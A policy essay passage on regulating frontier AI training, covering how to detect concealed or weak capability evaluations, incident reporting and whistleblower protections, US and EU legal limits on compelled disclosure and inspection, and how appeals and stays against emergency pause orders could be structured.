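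Outside testers can catch weak testing. If they repeat the tests on two of the ten checkpoints, chosen at random, and get much higher scores, the company should have to explain the difference. The retest would always include a weakly tested checkpoint if the company tested weakly at all ten, but would have only a 20% chance of including it if there were just one. Legislators have struggled to make outside testing a legal requirement. CSIS notes that drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included third-party evaluation requirements, which were removed before the bills became law.

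Developers have less reason to hide a failed evaluation if the authority is lenient when they report it. Since 1976, US pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though the protection excludes accidents and crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries and treats whether reports go to a regulator or another agency as a basic design decision. The regulator has to receive reports of failed evaluations because it may need to stop a training run within hours. Near misses with no immediate danger could go to a separate body.

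Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for candid early reports, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting. Prompt reporting could spare a company fines over the failed test and keep its report out of private lawsuits, but it shouldn't cancel the pause or stop a hacking victim from suing with other evidence.

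Penalties for concealment have to be large because regulators will miss some cases. Hiding the day-60 result could save the company $67.2 million. If the company has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $336 million to make concealment unprofitable. The maximum fine under the amended RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Loss of the licence would be a stronger threat. IAPS suggested that developers pay in advance and get the money back gradually for taking part in good faith, so the government wouldn't have to collect a fine. But heavy penalties for hiding results could encourage developers to avoid testing, so they work only if tests are mandatory.

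The graded response described earlier also makes thorough testing cheaper for the company, because a first alarm doesn't lead straight to a pause.

### Protecting the people who know

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. If whistleblower protections raised that chance from 20% to 50%, the fine needed to deter concealment in the example would fall from $336 million to $134 million.

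SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover a cluster engineer who notices that a paused run is still going. The Illinois law bans company rules and contracts that prevent covered employees from disclosing violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, though the state's general labour law gives some protection. CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity. The EU's whistleblowing directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

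Federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A company that conceals a failed test may not currently be breaking any law, so an employee who sends the results to an official takes a risk. A licence that required companies to report failed tests would change that by making concealment a violation. The licence should also protect people who report a model they reasonably believe is dangerous, even if the company has followed every rule, and this protection should include contractors, who often run the tests.

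### Limits under American law

An American authority would have to respect four legal limits. Some affect even a confidential report, while others matter mainly if the government publishes it.

| Limit | Confidential report to the regulator | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Small problem for facts, larger for opinions | Larger problem, especially for opinions |
| Trade secrets | Little problem while officials keep the secret | The government may owe compensation |
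| Unreasonable searches | Limits inspections and demands for records | Adds nothing |
| Self-incrimination | No privilege for the company, but individuals can refuse to testify | Adds nothing |

**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" services to mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. The Supreme Court allowed this because the statement was factual and uncontroversial, concerned the lawyer's own services and helped to prevent deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court held that California probably couldn't make anti-abortion pregnancy centres advertise the state's abortion services, because the notice concerned somebody else's services and a controversial subject.

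*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI reporting. California required social media companies to send the attorney general reports on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, which the state would publish. A federal appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on contested political questions. An AI company would have a better chance of resisting an order to publish a declaration that its model poses a catastrophic risk, which is partly an opinion, than an order to publish a hacking score of 45%, which is a fact. The company could also argue that *Zauderer* doesn't apply because it concerned advertising, and an unreleased model has no customers to deceive.

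Confidentiality reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Drug companies routinely send regulators confidential safety data. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give the state those assessments on request, even though the state had to keep them confidential. The court objected to making businesses give opinions and then act on them by restricting what children could see. Reports about a model's hacking ability don't raise that censorship concern. An authority would still be safer asking for measurements, logs and assessments the company has already written than asking it to write a new opinion on its model's dangers.

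These arguments may soon reach the courts. According to Alston & Bird, a December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. The order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the Environmental Protection Agency disclosing the company's safety data and using it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to compensate the owner for destroying them. Whether it did depended on the law when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted then could require compensation. From 1978 the law specified how the agency could use and disclose applicants'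 data, and a company that applied anyway had accepted those terms.

The licence should therefore state before the run which results the authority may publish, though this may not prevent a legal dispute. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. An AI company could argue that permission to use its own chips is not a special benefit either. The authority would reply that a dangerous model is more like a pesticide than like raisins.

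Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter business premises without consent. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court made an exception for a Brooklyn junkyard because its trade was closely regulated, the state had a strong interest in preventing car theft, surprise visits were necessary, and the statute limited when and where officers could search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend the exception to hotels, whose guest registers the police wanted to see on demand. It said it had recognised only liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards as closely regulated industries. It held that hotels must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they face a penalty for refusing it.

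AI training might become a fifth industry open to inspection without a warrant if Congress regulated it closely, since the Court stressed that hotels, unlike the four industries already in that category, pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. An authority shouldn't count on this, so it could also make agreed inspections a condition of the licence and arrange for a judge to be available the same day to review disputed demands. If an agent were attacking outside computers, the usual emergency exception would probably apply.

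**Self-incrimination.** A company can't withhold records on the ground that they would incriminate it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man had to give a grand jury his companies' records even though he was their sole shareholder. Prosecutors could use the records, but they couldn't tell a jury that he personally had produced them. A developer must therefore hand over its test logs, but an engineer who fears prosecution can refuse to explain them. Giving the engineer immunity in exchange for testimony may help the investigation more than a prosecution would.

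### Dangerous details and secret orders

A full report could help the people the authority is trying to stop. Transcripts from a biology test may contain working instructions, and those from a hacking test may describe previously unreported flaws, like the two Astra found in browser software. Even the access records would show a thief where the weights are stored. Only officials who need these details should see them.

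But if the authority keeps its thresholds secret, a company can't plan its security for the run, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. The federal government's classified cyber benchmark is already a step toward such secrecy. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but that doesn't justify hiding the level of ability that triggers action. The authority could describe the threshold publicly in words, publish example tasks and the tests' error rates, and keep the real tasks secret.

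A secret pause order is harder to defend than a secret test. Legislators could not tell whether the authority used its powers too often or not at all, other developers would not be warned, and employees would have important information about the company's value that its investors lacked. An order forbidding the company to mention the pause would also raise a free-speech problem. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), which concerned secret demands for customer records in national security investigations, a federal appeals court held that the government had to justify the secrecy to a judge if the recipient objected to it.

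The authority could publish a short notice within a week of each order, naming the company, the kind of danger, the activities the order stops and the date it expires. The authority could also apply New York's rule for companies' published documents to its own notices. Under that rule, anyone who removes information must describe what kind it is and why they removed it, as far as safety allows, and keep the full version for five years. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, the technical details can wait until the software's maker has fixed it, which commonly takes up to 90 days. The notice can appear long before then because it doesn't have to name the software.

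## Appealing against an order

A company that thinks a pause order is mistaken will want it lifted at once. In the hypothetical training run, each day of pause leaves $4.8 million of chips idle. But mistakenly granting a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal, could let a dangerous model finish training. If the model's weights were stolen during the stay, the authority could not undo the theft by winning the appeal.

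### Why the order comes before the hearing

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means some kind of hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading case on when the hearing can come afterwards. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that officials owed him a full hearing before stopping them. The Court considered what he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to lead to a mistake and how much a better one would help, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings. It decided that the full hearing could take place after the benefits stopped.

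A developer's case differs from Eldridge's in what the appellant could lose and in the risk to the public. People who won the later hearing received full retroactive relief, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge* notes, but a developer that wins its appeal may never recover the cost of its idle chips. Letting training continue during the appeal could also put people in danger, which continuing Eldridge's payments did not.

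The orders at issue in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) are closer to a pause order. A 1977 federal law told officials to stop a surface mine immediately if a violation put the public in immediate danger. Congress had in mind disasters such as the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood, when a dam made of mine waste collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. A trial court blocked the immediate orders because three that inspectors had issued against one company were overturned on appeal. The court also thought officials should answer a request for temporary relief within 24 hours, rather than the five days the law allowed.

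The U.S. Supreme Court reversed both rulings. It found the law's criteria specific enough to limit mistakes and treated the three overturned orders as a sign that the appeals worked. It held that when only property is at stake, a later hearing and court decision are enough.

An AI authority could rely on *Hodel*, within limits. The Court approved orders issued under published criteria, so an order based on a secret threshold would be harder to defend. The Court also said that a pattern of abuse might change the result. A developer would argue that training involves speech as well as property, which would strengthen its claim to a prompt decision by a judge. The emergency argument justifies stopping a run on the day of a failed retest, but it is a much weaker reason to renew the order two weeks later without having heard the company.

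### How quickly other reviews work

In all the procedures below, the order stays in force when the company appeals. The procedures differ in how soon someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the order.

| Order | First chance of relief | Full decision |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation emergency order | The company or pilot asks within 48 hours, and a separate agency answers within 5 days | Within 60 days |
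| Immediate US nuclear order | The company asks a hearing board to set aside the immediate effect, and the regulator's staff reply within 5 days | No fixed deadline |
| US surface mine order | The Secretary of the Interior answers a request within 5 days | The order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine |
| British prohibition notice | The company asks a tribunal to suspend the notice | No fixed deadline |
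| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days of the company's application | A court can usually act only after a final order |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | The company asks within 48 hours, and the Secretary of Homeland Security answers within 5 days | An appeals court decides, with no fixed deadline |

The aviation procedure is the best model. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a pilot or an airline at once, but a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, hears the appeal. The board first decides whether there is an emergency. If there isn't, the order is on hold until the board decides whether it was right. A five-day deadline suits such a narrow question. The 60 days allowed for the rest of the appeal would be too long for the invented training run, which has only 40 days left.

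In Britain, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which gives a company time to fix a less urgent problem, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. In 2018, almost five years after inspectors issued a notice over Chevron's corroded stairways, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the tribunal could consider metal tests done after their visit. A body that hears appeals against AI orders needs to be able to consider later evidence too, because the best evidence about a checkpoint may come from a retest that finishes after the order is issued.

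The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeal procedure of the current AI bills. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order. The Secretary would then have to hand over all the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence", the standard used for immediate orders in nuclear regulation. But the Secretary, who issued the order, would also decide the appeal or choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

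The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would also delay court review for a long time. If the company in the invented run received a provisional order on day 60 and applied for a hearing the same day, the Secretary could take until day 90 to decide. Except for constitutional claims, the company could go to court only after a final order, and by then the pause would have idled $144 million of chips. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without making it final, no court could rule on whether the evidence had justified the pause, which could last up to 45 days.

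The Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids this problem. If the Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't answer within five days, that counts as a refusal. The company has 60 days from the order to go to a federal appeals court, and the bill doesn't seem to require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first.

Congress could still fix the FRONTIER Act. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session in September to amend it. By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

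### An order that a court blocked

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a major oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued with other companies, and on 22 June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium.

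In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Feldman accepted that the government could respond to the disaster, but found that the department had not connected its evidence to the scope of the order. It had not adequately explained why one rig's failure made all the others an immediate danger, or why the order applied to water deeper than 500 feet. Its report had also given the impression that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium. The engineers had reviewed the report's safety recommendations, but several objected publicly that they had never agreed to a blanket halt.

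An appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling for the companies, but the pause on drilling largely continued. On 12 July, Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second, which was based on the type of drilling equipment rather than water depth and came with a longer explanation. He lifted it in October.

An AI authority that stopped every frontier run after one company's failure would risk having its order blocked, as the drilling moratorium was in *Hornbeck*. It should instead explain what each run it stops has in common with the one that failed, and record, in its outside experts' own words, what they agreed to. *Hornbeck* also shows that a federal court can act within weeks, though Judge Feldman was reviewing a short written report. A judge would need much more help to assess an argument about elicitation.

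### Who gets several chances

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill gives technical questions to specialists. The agency's head appoints human "AI Judges", and a randomly drawn panel of three decides each permit application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A company that loses can appeal to a board with fixed members, which may consider the whole application afresh. After that, the company can go to court.

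Mowshowitz thinks it is backwards to give a company several chances to get a model approved. Criminal courts let defendants appeal because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake a court can make. In AI licensing, he argues, the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous model. He would prefer less demanding requirements and fewer appeals.

Each appeal gives a company another chance to get a dangerous model approved. If the panel, the board and the court each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving such a model, a company that keeps appealing has a 14% chance of success. Appeals also protect harmless models. If each body had an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing one, all three would refuse it less than 1% of the time.

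One reply is that the three decisions aren't really independent attempts. A court normally asks whether the agency followed the law and had reasons for its decision, so it won't approve a model just because three new people read the test results differently. The public also gets more than one chance after a pause order, since the authority can test the next checkpoint and issue a new order. Appeals are also the main protection against officials who punish a company for its politics.

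Mowshowitz's objection applies most strongly to the board's fresh review. A licence could allow one technical appeal, open to both sides, and then limit the court to reviewing legal errors. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post wanted something close to this, with technical people deciding on approval and judges making sure the process was fair.

### A timetable for AI

The appeal has to fit inside the 14-day pause. Under the timetable proposed earlier, a duty officer can stop a run for 72 hours before a senior official confirms the order. That official should hear the company first, even if only in a call of an hour or two. This would catch simple mistakes, such as a score from the wrong checkpoint. A workable sequence after that might be:

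1. The company appeals within 24 hours of the confirmation, and the authority hands over its evidence the same day.
2. Three experts from a standing list, none of whom took part in the order, examine the case. They can run tests on the developer's isolated machines and question its engineers.
3. Within five days of the appeal, the experts uphold the order, narrow it or lift it, and give written reasons.
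4. Either side can then go to a designated federal court, which decides within three days whether to grant a stay.

If the duty officer stopped the run on day 60, the senior official would confirm the order by day 63. The experts would decide by day 69 and the court by about day 73, allowing a day to file. The company would lose up to $62 million in idle chips, but it would have two independent decisions before the order expired on day 74.

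The authority would have to choose a list of experts before the run. They would need security clearances and no financial interest in the developer or its rivals. Drawing each panel at random from the list makes it harder for either side to pick a friendly one, though Mowshowitz worries that random panels also make decisions less predictable. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, since later panels could follow them. The forecasts that a developer files under the *Certified Safe* proposal would also help, because the experts could compare the disputed score with the company's own prediction.

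In five days, experts can check whether a grader accepted fake successes or whether test answers had leaked, but they can't reliably determine what a frontier model can do. METR has sometimes failed to establish that with far more time. The experts should therefore ask whether the evidence met the licence's trigger and whether the order is proportionate to the danger. Arguments that the model is safe belong in the restart case.

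Some appeals will still be unfinished when the order lapses. American courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, but they make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for review and are likely to recur between the same parties. A developer that trains several models a year could probably use this exception. Without it, the authority might issue a series of short orders without having to defend any of them on appeal.

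### The test for a stay

Federal courts generally apply the test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) when deciding whether to grant a stay. The judge gives the most weight to whether the company has made a strong showing that it will win and whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The judge also considers whether a stay would injure others and where the public interest lies.

Courts usually don't count lost money as irreparable harm, because a winner can collect damages later. But the government is immune from most claims for damages, and some courts treat financial losses as irreparable when they can't be recovered. A law that compensated companies for mistaken orders would therefore weaken their case for a stay.

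The FRONTIER Act is stricter than *Nken*. It would let a court stay a final order only after determining that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a strong showing of likely success would not be enough. This protects the public from a hasty stay, but the judge will take longer to decide. For an order that lasts only 14 days, the *Nken* test is probably better, as long as the judge has to consider separately what each part of the order prevents.

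A wrong stay is much less dangerous if the judge considers each part of the order separately. The bans on outside network access and on copying the weights place little burden on the company, so they should normally stay in force even if the judge lets training resume. The judge could also allow only a limited amount of training. In the invented run, ten more days would raise the hacking score from 45% to about 54%, whereas a stay lasting until the final judgment could let the run finish with a score of 80%.

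### Evidence the company can't see

The authority may rely on evidence that the company hasn't seen and can't easily answer, such as classified test questions, intelligence about foreign hackers or another developer's trade secrets. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. A federal appeals court held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could keep the classified evidence secret.

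The FRONTIER Act would go further in the developer's favour by requiring the Secretary to share everything the order is based on, with no exception for classified information. Officials might then leave out their best evidence, or not issue the order at all. As a compromise, they could give the developer the score, the test method, the error rates and a summary of anything secret. They could show the rest to the developer's security-cleared lawyers and experts, who couldn't pass on the details.

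For most pause orders, this problem should be smaller than in *Ralls*. The developer already has the model and its logs, and can see what the model did in a test on the developer's own machines, though it may not know how the authority graded the result. An order based entirely on intelligence reports would be harder to contest, and the judge should read those reports personally.

### Outsiders who think an order is too weak

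Anyone who sues in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own. In *Hornbeck*, the companies that sued supplied the drilling industry, and their lost business was enough. People who fear a model have a much harder time showing an injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who objected to looser rules on an abortion drug could not show one, so the Supreme Court dismissed their case without deciding whether the rules were safe. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts also usually won't review an agency's decision not to act.

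A company whose systems the model had already attacked could probably sue, but a member of the public who feared a future attack probably couldn't. This adds to the imbalance Mowshowitz criticised, because anyone who loses money from a strict order can go to court, while the people endangered by a lenient one usually can't.

Congress can't remove the requirement that people show an injury to sue in federal court, but it can let more people use the authority's own appeals process. Under American mining law, both the mine's operator and miners' representatives can contest a decision to end a withdrawal order. An AI law could give the same right to state attorneys general and to companies that the model has attacked.

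Jules Robins, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, praised the 2024 model bill for giving a second official, the deputy administrator responsible for the public interest, standing to contest a decision by an agency head who is not cautious enough. The deputy would already have access to confidential test results that outsiders would lack, but Robins worried that confidentiality rules might stop the deputy from acting. The law should say explicitly that the deputy can see everything and can appeal to the expert panel. To prevent delay, the deputy should have the same deadline to appeal as the company.

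A right to sue for damages would help people harmed by a model that a company kept running during a pause. The U.S. Code gives a similar right to anyone injured by a surface mine operator's violation of an order or permit, and the damages include the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses.

### How judges treat technical judgement

For 40 years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They still give weight to an agency's findings of fact. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court held that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

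Under the two rulings, a judge would treat questions of law and questions of fact differently in a dispute over a pause order. The Secretary's opinion would not bind the judge on a question of law, such as whether the FRONTIER Act's phrase "was trained" includes a model on day 60 of its run. The judge would probably accept the Secretary's answer to a question of fact, such as whether two failed hacking tests show a serious danger, if it was well explained. Some questions mix law and fact, such as whether a weakness in security makes a risk "imminent".

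Agencies can lose even under the deferential standard, as Salazar did, if their reasons don't fit their orders. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly leave some choices to an agency. A licensing law should therefore expressly let the authority set the alarm levels and choose the tests. Otherwise a judge might have to decide whether a score of 55% counts as a "dangerous capability" based only on the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

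Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, although it can act first in an urgent case. The developer can then challenge the decision at the EU's General Court within two months. The decision stays in force during the challenge, but the court's president can suspend it if the developer has a plausible case, the matter is urgent and the balance of interests favours the developer. Financial loss rarely counts as urgent unless it threatens the company's survival, so a large developer would find it hard to get an order to pause training suspended.

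The General Court allows the Commission some freedom in complex technical assessments. In the merger case *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the EU's highest court held that judges must still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the conclusion. A full judgment often takes more than a year, so for a training run, usually only the president's interim decision would matter.

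### Mistaken orders and dishonest appeals

A company that wins its appeal may still have lost tens of millions of dollars. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and *Hodel* left open whether the mining law might result in such a taking in particular cases. A short pause in training probably wouldn't count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. The law that allows people to sue the government for negligence also excludes most decisions that involve an official's discretion.

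The EU allows claims for damages over sufficiently serious breaches of law, but the awards can be small. Schneider Electric claimed about €1.7 billion after the Commission wrongly blocked its merger with Legrand, and received €50,000.

There is a good argument for paying companies more than this. An authority that bears some of the cost of its mistakes has a reason to test carefully and decide quickly, and a company that expects compensation has less reason to fight the order or hide a bad result. But officials could become too timid. If the money came out of the authority's budget, one mistaken order could cost more than its inspectors' salaries for a year.

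A fund that all licensed developers pay into would reduce that fear. On the earlier figures, pauses for confirmed false alarms would cost about $5 million on average per harmless run, or 1% of the cost of the hypothetical run. The fund should pay less than the full loss, because a company can use its chips for other work and should have a reason to do so. It should pay only if the alarm proves false, for instance because of a faulty grader, and the company reported everything on time. A company whose model was dangerous but whose safeguards proved adequate has no claim, because the order was right when the authority made it.

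If the order stays in force during an appeal, a company gains no extra training time by appealing, so it has less reason to bring a weak case. Mining law requires an operator to place the amount of a fine in escrow before contesting it, which prevents the operator from appealing just to delay payment. The operator gets the money back with interest if it wins. *Due Process in Surface Mining Regulation* (Esterman, 1982) reported that this rule had survived legal challenges. An AI authority could use the same rule for fines, but requiring money up front to contest a pause would mostly discourage smaller developers with good cases.

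Penalties should target dishonesty. A company that gave the experts a weakened copy of its model, or left out the transcripts that hurt its case, could win an appeal it deserved to lose. The 2024 model bill would make it a felony to knowingly lie in a permit application, and the same rule should apply to appeals. For appeals that are honest but hopeless, the company could pay the panel's costs. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lets the Secretary reject, without a full review, a repeated request to lift an order if the request contains no substantial new facts.
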